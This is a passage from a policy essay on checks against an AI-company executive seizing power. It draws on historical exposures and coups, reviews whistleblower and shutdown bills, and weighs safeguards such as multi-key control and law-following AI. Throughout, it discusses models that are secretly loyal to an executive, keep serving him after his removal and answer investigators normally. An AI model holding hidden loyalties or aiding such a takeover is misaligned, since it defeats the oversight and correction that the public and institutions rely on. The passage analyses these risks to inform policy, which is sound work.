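Officials who take part would use every protection available to them. Courts could still issue orders, but the US marshals who enforce federal court orders belong to the Justice Department. Congress could impeach the President, but conviction takes two-thirds of the Senate and no president has ever been convicted. States could do more, because federal pardons do not cover state crimes and several states have shown that they will sue an AI company. But defendants could try to move a state case to federal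 court by claiming that they had acted for federal officials, and state police would have trouble seizing a data centre guarded by federal officers.

None of these shields protects the company from allied governments, which could seize its data centres on their own territory, share their intelligence with the public and stop exporting chips or parts to it. But they could not easily reach machines in the United States, and a country that relied on American troops for its defence might hesitate to try.

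Even a complicit president would need many officials to cooperate. In March 2004, more than a year before the press revealed the wiretapping programme, senior Justice Department officials threatened to resign over part of it, and Bush changed the programme. Departments also pursue different aims. This year the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk while the Commerce Department had an agreement to test the company's models before release. An executive who had won over one department could still face an investigation by another.

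Officials who merely tolerate the power grab may believe the logs and dislike the executive, but fear that stopping him would give China the lead. In scenarios by Kastner and 80,000 Hours, this fear leads the government to merge rival projects. It gives officials a reason to keep the models, but not necessarily to keep the executive in control of them. The Cairo Review describes a "soft nationalization" in which the government gains control over access, custody and release while the company stays in private hands. Officials could use such powers to remove the executive without shutting anything down. However, if the models were secretly loyal to him, they would still serve him after his removal.

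Courts might share the officials' caution. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend Anthropic's label. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military's AI supply during a conflict. A threat to democratic government would carry more weight than one company's revenue, but a judge might still be reluctant to withdraw a model that soldiers were using. Congress could make that choice easier by paying for a replacement or requiring the company to hand its models to another operator. States and allies could press for the same arrangement, especially if they had their own suppliers and less to lose from a shutdown.

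Exposure should help most when officials have been deceived, because they would want to act once they knew the truth. But they might ask the disloyal models to assess the logs. They might also shield the company in good faith, much as Germany's financial regulator protected the payments firm Wirecard from its accusers. The people best placed to correct them would have their own evidence and use a different AI supplier. A state attorney general could subpoena the company's records, an allied government could test the models separately, and a judge could question the company's engineers under oath.

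A congressional committee could also question officials and staff with security clearances in closed session, but it would need enough votes to issue a subpoena. After OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers, Representative Greg Casar said he would send the company a letter demanding transparency, according to Common Dreams, but a letter from one member has no legal force.

Outsiders could learn something about officials' motives by offering them a credible plan to keep essential models running under someone else's control. Officials who mainly feared China would have little reason to refuse. Officials who had been deceived might refuse until they saw better evidence. Officials who were taking part in the power grab would need another excuse for refusing.

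## Historical cases of exposed power grabs and corporate wrongdoing

Officials do not always need an excuse. On 9 November 1898, white citizens of Wilmington, North Carolina, publicly declared that they would "never again be ruled by men of African origin", as quoted in a documentary on Twin Cities PBS. The next day an armed mob burned the city's Black newspaper, killed Black residents and forced the mayor, the aldermen and the police chief to resign. The mob's leader, Alfred Waddell, became mayor. A state commission later substantiated 22 deaths (Blanchard, 2020, *1898 — Nov 10, White Racial Riot & Political Violence*), but other estimates run into the hundreds.

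Everyone knew what had happened, and it was plainly illegal. The governor called out the militia, but the militiamen sided with the mob. President McKinley received appeals for help but sent no troops. The journalist Aaron Randle notes that nobody was ever prosecuted. According to History News Network's *Report calls 1898 N.C. riot an insurrection*, white supremacists in state office then passed laws that kept Black citizens from voting until the civil rights movement. The people with the most reason to reverse the coup therefore had no peaceful way to do it. The winners also controlled how people remembered it. The Equal Justice Initiative recounts that for nearly a century, textbooks described a spontaneous riot and treated the plotters as heroes. The state legislature didn't set up its commission until 2000.

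The table compares Wilmington with eight other cases. The cases are varied but not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate.

| Case | What became public, and when | Who could have acted | What was missing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilmington coup | Everything, November 1898 | Governor, President, prosecutors | Willingness | The plotters kept power |
| East India Company | Conquest and corruption, by 1772 | Parliament | Willingness, time | Hastings acquitted in 1795 |
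| ITT in Chile | Company memos, March 1972 | US government and Congress | Willingness | Coup in September 1973 |
| Business Plot | Sworn testimony, November 1934 | Justice Department | Belief, perhaps a broken rule | No charges and no coup |
| Wirecard | Alleged forgery, January 2019 | Regulator, prosecutors | Belief, some authority | Collapse in June 2020 |
| Post Office | Doubts about software, May 2009 | Post Office, ministers, courts | Belief, willingness | Convictions quashed from 2020 |
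| USAID | Closure of the agency, early 2025 | Courts, Congress | Time, perhaps willingness | The agency closed |
| Watergate | Burglary, June 1972 | Congress, courts | Nothing, in the end | The President resigned in 1974 |
| South Korea | Martial law, December 2024 | National Assembly | Nothing | Martial law ended in six hours |

### Governments that shared the gains

The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, is probably the closest precedent for a company taking over a state. In 1757 its forces under Robert Clive defeated the ruler of Bengal, after Clive had secretly won over one of the ruler's commanders. From 1765 the Company collected Bengal's taxes. Parliament had authority over the Company and investigated. In 1773 the House of Commons found that Clive had acquired £234,000 in Bengal, then voted that he had done his country great service.

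In 1787 the Commons impeached Warren Hastings, the East India Company's former governor-general. Edmund Burke led the impeachment, which Monaghan treats as an attempt to hold the Company to account. According to AM Digital, the trial lasted seven years and ended in complete acquittal. Thomas Macaulay's *In the spring of 1795, Hastings is finally, anticlimactically, and overwhelmingly acquitted* attributes the delay to the House of Lords, which sat for half the year and could spare the case only a few days in a busy session. Macaulay thought a well-organised court would have finished in three months.

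A faster trial might not have helped the people of Bengal. Hastings had already left office, so a conviction would only have punished him. According to a biography on ibiblio, the acquittal in effect ratified acts that had brought large profits to both the Company and the British nation. Parliament gradually tightened its control over the Company, and in 1858, a century after Clive's victory, the British government took over its Indian territories. Ministers had regained power from a company that had grown too strong, but they kept the territories it had taken. Officials who removed a plotting AI executive might similarly be tempted to keep his models.

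ITT, an American conglomerate, owned most of Chile's telephone company and expected to lose it if the socialist Salvador Allende became president. During the 1970 election campaign, ITT gave $350,000 to one of Allende's opponents, with advice from the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), according to the Church Committee's *Covert Action in Chile* (1975), a report by US Senate staff. After Allende won the most votes, ITT offered the CIA up to $1 million to help keep him out of office, but the agency declined. The columnist Jack Anderson began publishing ITT's internal memos in March 1972, almost 18 months before Chile's armed forces overthrew Allende.

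The leak hurt ITT's finances. Chile had already taken over running the telephone company, and Opinion Archives' *ITT in Chile* expected the memos to ruin ITT's chances of compensation. A US government insurer refused ITT's claim in 1973, though arbitrators later overruled the insurer. But the US government's own, much larger campaign against Allende continued. Senior officials denied the campaign at Senate hearings. According to Progreso Weekly's *The CIA-in-Chile scandal at 50*, the CIA's director contradicted them in secret testimony in 1974, after Allende's death. Prosecutors charged two ITT officials with lying to the Senate, then dropped the cases in 1979 because trials would have revealed secrets.

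Nobody has shown that ITT caused the coup. The CIA turned down ITT's largest offer, and Chilean officers planned the coup and carried it out. The Church Committee found no evidence that the US government took part directly, although the government had spent millions of dollars supporting Allende's opponents. The Harvard Crimson's *Coverup in The Senate* (1975) argued that the committee's conclusions rested on half-truths and omissions. Either way, journalists exposed ITT early enough, but the US government, its more powerful partner, remained free to keep working against Allende.

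### Accusers who seemed less credible than the accused

In November 1934 Smedley Butler, a retired Marine general, told a congressional committee under oath that a bond salesman named Gerald MacGuire, speaking for wealthy backers, had asked him to lead an army of veterans against President Roosevelt. Newspapers began dismissing the story as soon as Butler had testified, according to *Smedley Butler & the “Business Plot,” Part I*. The committee cut some testimony from its report as hearsay, but said in its final report that it had verified Butler's main statements. According to MuckRock's *The General, the FBI, and the fascist plot to overthrow democracy*, FBI head J. Edgar Hoover told the committee's chairman that one letter about the affair showed no federal crime and required no action. MacGuire died a month after the final report, and nobody faced charges.

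The alleged Business Plot of 1933 is a weak example of exposure failing, because no coup took place. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. doubted that the republic had been in much danger. If the plan was serious, Smedley Butler, the retired general who said he was asked to lead it, had probably stopped it by refusing, well before he told Congress.

When journalists exposed wrongdoing at Wirecard, the German authorities believed the company. In January 2019 the Financial Times reported that Wirecard had allegedly used forged and backdated contracts. Its share price fell, and Wirecard said it was the victim of market manipulation. On 18 February the financial regulator, BaFin, banned investors from betting against the shares, the first such ban for a single company, according to DW. In April BaFin filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. A review of more than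 half of the trading had by then found no clear evidence of wrongdoing, according to Bloomberg's *Wirecard Regulator Pursued Critics After a Probe Found Nothing* (2021). A Munich prosecutor eventually dropped the case against the journalists, PYMNTS reports.

BaFin's head later told members of parliament that the regulator could do little because Wirecard counted as a technology firm, according to City AM's *Head of German regulator calls Wirecard fraud a ‘massive criminal act’*. Regulators may well face the same difficulty with an AI company that fits no existing category. But BaFin had enough authority to act against Wirecard's critics. Its head resigned after the scandal, according to DW's *Wirecard* (2022).

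The fraud ended in June 2020, nearly 17 months after the first of those reports, when two Philippine banks said they held none of the €1.9 billion that was supposed to be in Wirecard's accounts there. Within a week the chief executive had resigned and the firm had filed for insolvency. Once somebody asked the right banks, they could settle the matter in a day by checking whether they held the money. No equivalent third party can confirm whom an AI model serves.

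The British Post Office prosecuted subpostmasters, who ran its local branches, because its Horizon accounting system, built by Fujitsu, showed money missing from those branches. Around 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The magazine Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in May 2009, but the prosecutions continued for six more years.

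English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. The official inquiry found that Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that Horizon could make errors (Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). But the Post Office could present the losses to each defendant as another case of a dishonest subpostmaster. That became much harder when about 550 subpostmasters sued together. In 2019 a High Court judge ruled that Horizon had contained serious faults, and in April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions.

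Hundreds of convictions still stood in January 2024, when ITV broadcast a drama about the Post Office scandal. Within ten days the government promised a law to quash the convictions, and Parliament passed it that May. The main facts had been public for years, so the drama probably made ministers more willing to act rather than better informed. The Post Office's *We apologise unreservedly* says that over £1.2 billion has gone to 9,100 people. The inquiry saw a real possibility that 13 others had killed themselves because of the scandal.

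### Courts overtaken by events

The dismantling of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which ran most American foreign aid, took far less time than any of these investigations. In January 2025 President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led in practice. *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk*, an opinion by Judge Theodore Chuang available on FindLaw, describes what followed. DOGE staff reached USAID's headquarters on about 27 January. That week they obtained the highest level of access to its computers and could read, send and delete any employee's email. Two security officials who tried to keep them out of classified areas were put on leave. By 3 February, Musk had posted that DOGE had spent the weekend "feeding USAID to the wood chipper", and the agency's website was down and its headquarters closed.

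This example is relevant because people who controlled an organisation's computers closed most of the organisation before a court could hear the case. It was not an insider power grab at a company. The President had ordered a review of foreign aid, senior officials approved most of the cuts, and courts have not finally decided whether anyone broke the law.

On 7 February, when 2,140 of USAID's 4,765 direct employees were already on leave, one judge temporarily stopped the agency from putting more staff on leave, but he later let the cuts continue. On 18 March, 50 days after DOGE arrived, another judge, Chuang, ruled that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution, because only Congress may abolish an agency it created. He warned that further delay would probably prevent him from granting full relief at the end of the case, but he left the mass dismissals in place because USAID's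 own officials had approved or ratified them and the workers had not sued USAID.

The Fourth Circuit appeals court suspended Chuang's order ten days later. In *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* (2025), two of the three judges thought Musk had probably acted as an adviser and that the workers had failed to sue everyone responsible. The third judge agreed with suspending the order. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported that the administration notified Congress that same day that it would cut most of USAID's programmes and move the rest to the State Department. The agency stopped running aid programmes on 1 July.

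The lawsuit has continued since USAID closed. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*, the workers complained in November 2025 that the government was dismantling the agency's databases, and Chuang warned officials about preserving evidence. In February 2026 he allowed lawyers to question senior officials, but the appeals court blocked the questioning in March (North Carolina Lawyers Weekly's *Mandamus blocks depositions of senior officials in USAID lawsuit* (2026)).

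A temporary ruling can also settle a dispute for good. In September 2025 another judge ordered the government to spend foreign aid money that Congress had approved. Saldinger and Miolene report in *Court watch* that on 26 September, four days before the money was due to expire, the Supreme Court let the government hold back $4 billion of it. The Court said it was not finally deciding who was right.

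Courts have been better able to stop officials who moved more slowly. Chuang cited a case from 1973, when President Nixon tried to close an anti-poverty agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, without Congress's approval. His officials stopped new funding and told local programmes to wind down over several months. A judge ruled against them while the agency still existed, so the ruling could still protect it.

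### Watergate and a night in Seoul

Nixon lost office over Watergate, though exposure alone did not remove him. On 17 June 1972 police arrested five burglars at the Democratic Party's offices, and newspapers soon linked them to Nixon's campaign. He still won re-election in a landslide that November. He resigned on 9 August 1974, almost 26 months after the arrests.

Several things kept the investigation going for that long. Nixon's opponents controlled both houses of Congress and could demand documents and witnesses. Burglary and obstruction of justice were plainly crimes. In July 1973 an aide revealed that Nixon had been recording his own conversations, which gave investigators evidence he could hardly call a forgery. When Nixon ordered the firing of the special prosecutor who wanted the tapes, the attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than carry out the order. A third official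 carried it out, but the public outcry led Nixon to surrender some tapes and accept a new prosecutor.

In July 1974 the Supreme Court unanimously ordered Nixon to hand over more tapes, and three of the eight justices who ruled were his own appointees. Nixon obeyed. One tape recorded him approving a plan to have the CIA obstruct the FBI's investigation, and leading Republicans told him that he no longer had enough support in the Senate to survive an impeachment trial. Delaying had gained him very little. He became weaker as the inquiry went on, whereas an AI executive whose models were spreading through government could become stronger.

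At about 10.30 pm on 3 December 2024, South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, and troops went to the National Assembly. Legislators climbed fences to enter, their staff blocked doors with furniture, and crowds gathered outside while people across the country watched live. At about 1 am, the 190 members who had reached the chamber, out of 300, voted unanimously to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4.30 am.

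The legislators could respond so quickly because the constitution required the President to lift martial law if a majority of all members, 151 people, demanded it. They had to assemble and vote, but they didn't have to investigate Yoon's motives, prove a crime or wait for a judge. Everyone had learned at the same time, from Yoon's broadcast, that something was wrong, and the vote made it clear to soldiers and officials which side was acting legally. Many soldiers were already moving slowly, and commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag legislators out.

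It took another four months to remove Yoon. His party boycotted the first impeachment vote on 7 December, the second succeeded a week later, and the Constitutional Court dismissed him in April 2025. The wait for the court's ruling was less dangerous because the Assembly had already ended martial law on the first night and suspended him from office within two weeks. An AI company's board could similarly revoke an executive's credentials immediately and decide later whether to dismiss him.

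### How often the wrongdoers lose

Data on coups show how often people seize power after an attempt has become public. Powell and Thyne's (2011) dataset, introduced in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, covers only illegal and overt attempts, so every attempt in it was visible by the time the plotters moved. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* counts 491 of these attempts since 1950, about half of which succeeded. A second dataset, which Timoneda uses, gives a similar success rate since 1946.

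This average covers periods with very different success rates. According to the Pew Research Center (2017), well over half of the attempts between 1946 and 1969 succeeded, but only a quarter of the 24 between 2010 and November 2017 did. A run of successful coups in Africa since 2020 suggests that the decline was not permanent. Powell and Thyne count an attempt as a success if the plotters hold power for seven days, so a coup reversed in the second week still counts as a success. Timoneda notes that nearly three-quarters of attempts took place in dictatorships, where fewer independent institutions could resist. The success rate in long-established democracies is probably lower.

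Executives exposed for dishonesty fare much worse than colonels. The finance scholars Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin (2008) traced 2,206 people whom US authorities held responsible for misstating companies' accounts, in 788 enforcement cases between 1978 and 2006. By the end of the proceedings, 93% had lost their jobs and 28% had faced criminal charges. This is the best statistical evidence that exposing executives leads to their removal, and it is much more encouraging than the famous scandals.

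However, the figure covers only people the authorities had already decided to pursue, so it leaves out executives whose regulators behaved as BaFin first did. The proceedings could also take years. Managers were more likely to lose their jobs when the misconduct had cost shareholders more and when the company was better governed. But a power grab might make shareholders richer, at least for a while, and a founder who controls most of the votes can block an ordinary dismissal.

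In a related study of 585 companies, the same scholars estimated that lost reputation cost a company about 7.5 times as much as all its legal penalties. Customers and investors punish a company they no longer trust, even if a court fines it little. Such a reaction would put pressure on an exposed AI company, unless its customers had no other supplier.

### Plots that leave no record

Nobody has a complete list of exposed power grabs, and including the missing ones would change the apparent success rate. *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts* points out that plotters risk prison or death, so they act only when they have some assurance of success. Suppose 100 officers each ask a colleague to join a coup. Eighty give up when the colleague refuses, so exposure to one person is enough to stop them. Ten of the remaining twenty succeed. A historian who could see only those twenty would report a success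 rate of 50%, when the true rate was 10%.

The Business Plot might have been one of those eighty if Butler had kept quiet. Similar conversations must have taken place in companies, with a finance director refusing to sign something and the chief executive dropping the idea. Newspapers rarely report these small successes, so the famous cases probably make exposure look less effective than it is.

But some failures also go unnoticed or are forgotten. If the subpostmasters had given up, their convictions would still look like ordinary thefts, and most Americans didn't hear of the Wilmington coup for decades. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2023) estimated that only about a third of frauds at large US companies come to light. They compared ordinary companies with former clients of Arthur Andersen, an audit firm that collapsed in 2002, because new auditors and investors suddenly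 scrutinized those clients much more closely. The undetected frauds aren't evidence of what happens after public exposure, but in some of them an employee probably reported the fraud and nobody believed it.

### What AI would change

In several of these cases, someone the plotters needed refused to help. Butler would not lead the veterans, two of Nixon's senior officials resigned, and Korean commanders did not carry out orders. An executive with a capable AI workforce would need help from fewer people. DOGE's cuts to more than $100 million in humanities grants are a small example. Two DOGE members used ChatGPT to decide which grants promoted diversity, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, and DOGE placed the acting chairman's signature on the cancellation letter. Officials reading the grants one by one would have taken far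 longer, and some might have objected. A judge ruled the cuts unlawful in May 2026, more than a year after the cancellations, but did not order the government to pay the money immediately.

Evidence is also easier to forge. Nixon could not plausibly claim that someone had imitated his voice for hundreds of hours, but a president could try that now. The Horizon cases suggest the opposite danger, that people may believe false records, since judges and juries trusted the computer's data over the defendants. An AI company's models might write the records, check them and explain them to investigators, who would struggle to find a witness independent of the company.

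On the other hand, an AI company is in some ways weaker than the East India Company, which had around 200,000 soldiers by the early nineteenth century and could fund itself from the taxes it collected. Investigators could also test a seized model for years, whereas they could no longer question MacGuire after he died in 1935. They might need that long, because a model that still followed a dismissed executive's instructions could keep answering questions as usual. Koreans, by contrast, could see that martial law was over when the soldiers left the Assembly.

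## Proposals to settle powers before an exposure

Nobody has written a rule for AI companies' chief executives like the one that let South Korean legislators end martial law overnight. Members of Congress, AI companies and researchers have made many partial proposals, but most were meant for accidents and runaway models and might not work against an executive who intended what happened.

### Protecting people who come forward

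Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with support from both parties. It would cover current and former employees as well as contractors, whom California's law leaves out. According to Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, they could report to Congress, the attorney general, most federal regulators or their own supervisors. An engineer fired for doing so could complain to the Labor Department and go to federal court to get her job back and double her lost wages. Her employer could not make her sign these rights away.

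An employee could report a breach of federal law, or a company's inadequate response to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. In the newspaper case, an engineer who had seen the team plant security holes in government software could point to national security without showing that anyone might die. She would be less safe if she had seen only the training that slanted the models' political advice.

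Luskin wants the bill to cover breaches of a company's own safety rules, which would help that engineer if the rules forbade secret training. In a 2024 open letter, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained of the same gap in ordinary whistleblower laws, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) note in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*.

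Of the six conditions, the bill would help most with belief, because engineers who can safely give their names make better witnesses than an anonymous file. It might also lead to exposure months earlier. But it gives nobody new authority over the company, and Luskin's list of protected recipients does not include newspapers. An employee who expected to be fired could abuse the bill by making a false report, but it would protect her only if she reasonably believed the report was true, and her report alone would not stop any model.

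The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that in late September Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November. It offers no reward to offset what employees who own company stock could lose by speaking out.

### Who could order a company to stop

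The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Anthropic then circulated its own draft among a few congressional offices, and Politico published it in October. Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive published a much stronger outline for legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

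The table compares Anthropic's draft with Amodei's outline. Details of the draft come from Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) and the podcast host Rob Wiblin, and details of the outline come mainly from the summary in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

| | Anthropic's draft bill | Amodei's outline |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge in Washington, if the Commerce Secretary asks | A government agency, under a defined procedure |
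| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | Unacceptable risk, which need not be imminent |
| Sources of danger | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, a model escaping its developer's control | The same, and other risks to national security |
| How long a stop lasts | 45 days, then the government must prove its case again | Presumably until the developer meets the agency's requirements |
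| Outside evaluators | Registered with the government, and companies may pay them | Government staff, or organisations the government licenses |
| State laws | Overrides those on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports | States may go further in most areas |

A Commerce Secretary who had read the logs in the newspaper case would struggle to get an order under Anthropic's draft. The slanted advice would not kill anyone. The security holes might create a risk of cyberattack, but Wiblin explains that the Secretary would have to show how and when a model could cause a catastrophe, and that no milder measure would prevent it. The judge would not defer to her on these points. No incident that AI companies have disclosed so far, including the attack on Hugging Face, has caused harm on that scale.

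If the Secretary were the executive's ally, nobody else could ask for an order. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* reports that the draft bars every other federal agency from halting a model on its own. The draft also lists halting a dangerous model among the powers that states would lose, although Wiblin notes that an apparent drafting mistake leaves this clause without effect.

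The draft would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model as well as its public release. This provision would matter a great deal in a power grab, because an executive could not escape an order by keeping the strongest model to himself. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a big improvement, even though he considers the bill unacceptable.

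Amodei's outline would let officials act earlier and on less proof. A secret loyalty might count as a risk to national security, though it would be safer for the outline to list secret loyalties explicitly. The outline also proposes a waiting period, initially perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve later ones. Amodei intends the wait to slow runaway self-improvement, but it would also give investigators time before a disloyal model could train its successor. It would work only if somebody could check that the executive was obeying it. The outline gives the main power to a federal agency, so it does little about officials who are unwilling to act.

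David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's science and technology council, objects that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the fixed costs of such rules, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). If he is right, the rules could drive out some of the rivals that customers would need as alternatives after an exposure. Amodei says the rules he supports apply entirely or disproportionately to the companies building the most advanced models.

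There is no public sign that Anthropic has revised its bill. Its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised in October to change the wording on state law so that states kept a role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. Wiblin points out that this change would still not let a state order a halt. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Charlie Bullock of LawAI called it very good but said that the only federal bill Anthropic had supported attempted none of what the essay describes (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026). Amodei has promised to make passing his five principles one of his top priorities. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) counted no new laws in the eleven weeks after his first essay.

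### Arrangements that need no court

Some proposals would put people, records or keys in place before an exposure, so that nobody would have to win a case first. The most advanced is to station outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies, as bank supervisors work inside large banks. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun doing this, and Mowshowitz's *AI #197* says OpenAI has announced at least some form of it. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz finds that evaluators aren't getting all the access employees have, partly because companies want to protect their intellectual property.

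On the morning the newspaper published the logs, an evaluator with real access could check whether the training run had happened and tell an attorney general the same day, saving the weeks that subpoenas took in 2026. But she could not stop the run, and the executive could remove her as long as the arrangement is voluntary. Her removal would at least give directors and suppliers a clear public signal, which several hundred pages of disputed logs might not.

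An evaluator could abuse her position by passing trade secrets to a rival, or to officials who wanted to pressure the company. The opposite danger is that she sees too little. In a comment quoted in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, Bullock warns that without government licensing, auditors would compete to offer AI companies the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

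Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a company write down each consequential decision before acting on it, including who made it, who objected and whether anyone could still undo it. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

A plotting executive would leave his secret training out of the record, but if the law required a record for every large training run, the omission would break a rule, whatever the run's purpose. Investigators could find unrecorded runs by comparing the records with the cloud company's bills, though they would miss a small run or one that the executive had described falsely. The records could also endanger honest employees, because the supervisor would hold the names of everyone who had objected, and a hostile government might demand them.

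Forethought recommends sharing the strongest AI capabilities with several independent groups, and building technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive branch. Courts could get the same access and expertise. A judge with a model as strong as the company's could test whether the logs were consistent with other evidence, and a congressional committee could examine the software that agencies had installed. This would help them both to believe an exposure and to act on it. But the accused company's own model might be loyal to the company, so a court would need a second supplier. Each additional user could also misuse the model. A committee chair, for example, could use it to plan a campaign. There is no public record of a court or legislature with guaranteed access to a company's strongest internal models.

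The last of these arrangements would divide control over weights and training. Forethought says a company's security should hold even against its senior executives. In practice, the training system might accept a change only after two people approved it with separate keys, and no one person could copy the weights. The board could then lock out an exposed chief executive within minutes by cancelling his key, without his cooperation.

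The arrangement fails if the executive chooses the other keyholder, or if his staff can build a second training system that doesn't require the keys. An outside keyholder would be harder for him to control, but could delay urgent repairs or demand favours in return for approval. If that keyholder were a government official, the government could veto what any model learned.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

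An executive with enough AI workers might not care who holds a key or which humans refuse to help him. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose AI agents that would be loyal to the people they work for only within the law, and would refuse to commit crimes or violate core parts of the constitution for anyone. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen". The proposal would start with government and other high-stakes settings, where officials' legal immunity often makes it hard to hold anyone responsible afterwards.

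O'Keefe and colleagues propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to comply. They argue that current models can already read laws and court decisions in ordinary language with some reliability, and that future agents could consult a lawyer in hard cases. Earlier writers imagined that programmers would have to translate a few laws into computer code.

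Suppose a judge in the newspaper case ordered the company to preserve its training records and stop supplying the disloyal models. Law-following agents would refuse to delete the records or to keep the models running, even if the executive's whole human staff stayed loyal to him. He would lose most of his workforce when the judge signed the order. With ordinary agents, the judge might have to wait for police to reach the data centres.

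The agents would be much less useful before anyone had obtained an order. In one of Forethought's examples, an AI system replaces a company's senior engineers and follows every legal instruction. The law does not clearly forbid secret loyalties, so the system will insert one if management asks. Forethought therefore wants a specific rule that AI systems doing research must refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security. A statute against secret loyalties would have a similar effect on any agent that followed the law.

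Executives who control training could also remove the limit. They would need human engineers or an AI system without the limit, since law-following agents should refuse if the law forbids removing it. Needing engineers would bring back some of the risk that an accomplice talks. But companies keep versions of their models with the safeguards switched off, as OpenAI did for the hacking tests that led to the July attack, so those versions would need the tightest control. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards but expects the safeguards to help anyway, partly because some leaders will consider seizing power only if they see a clear opportunity.

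It is also unclear whom the agents should obey when officials disagree. If a judge ordered the models shut down and the President used an emergency statute to order that they keep running, agents that gave priority to the President would protect a plot he supported. A forged court order could also paralyse an honest company, so courts would have to sign their orders digitally. O'Keefe and colleagues report that leading companies already instruct their agents to follow the law, but making this a legal duty, as they propose, would be a major change.

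### How a power to stop could serve a power grab

A plotter could use a power to halt AI companies against his rivals. In Kastner's scenario, the closure of rival companies greatly helps the executive. The plotter might also be the president. Wiblin argues that the most dangerous arrangement is for the same people to control AI companies, the military and the intelligence agencies. Anthropic has some reason to agree, because a judge found in August that the government had punished it for public criticism. Bullock thinks that even someone who takes safety seriously might want to weaken the FRONTIER Act's emergency shutdown if they don't trust the executive branch to use it responsibly.

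The accusation could also be false. A rival or a foreign intelligence service could use a model to fabricate incriminating logs, then send them to a newspaper. Anthropic pays SpaceX about $40 million a day for computing power, so a false alarm that left this capacity idle for three days would waste about $125 million, not counting lost customers.

One answer is to require several keyholders to agree. Suppose five keyholders vote independently on a halt, and each has a 70% chance of voting for it if the accusation is true and a 10% chance if it is false. These figures are invented.

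| Votes needed | Chance of a halt if the accusation is true | Chance of a halt if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Three of five | 84% | 0.9% |
| Five of five | 17% | 0.001% |

Requiring votes from three of the five keyholders prevents nearly all the false halts and still allows most of the justified ones. If all five had to agree, the executive could block a halt by winning over only one. But five keyholders might be little better than one if the President appointed them all or if one good forgery would fool them all. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general, whom the President does not appoint, go to the same court that the Commerce Secretary would use. A judge would still have to approve the order, so one ambitious attorney general could not halt a company alone.

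Time limits reduce the harm from a false accusation, because the stop ends unless somebody renews it. But the 45-day limit in Anthropic's draft would also help a guilty executive, who could spend the time hiding evidence and then demand that the government prove everything again. A better rule would allow a stop of a few days on modest evidence and require much stronger proof to extend it.

Judicial review can come before or after the government stops a model. Cimino says a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency and compares the draft to workplace safety rules, under which officials ask a judge to restrain an imminent danger. Mowshowitz would rather let the government stop the model first and have the company challenge the decision in court soon afterwards. His approach is faster, but it protects an innocent company only if the judge can see the government's evidence and knows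 enough to assess it.

How much protection is needed also depends on what the order does. An official who pauses a training run gains little personally unless he is helping a rival, but one who takes custody of the weights might be able to use them. So a law could let a few people order a short pause but require a court's approval and several keyholders for any transfer of control. Even then, the law should bar whoever holds the weights from running the models for their own purposes.

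### What companies have tried

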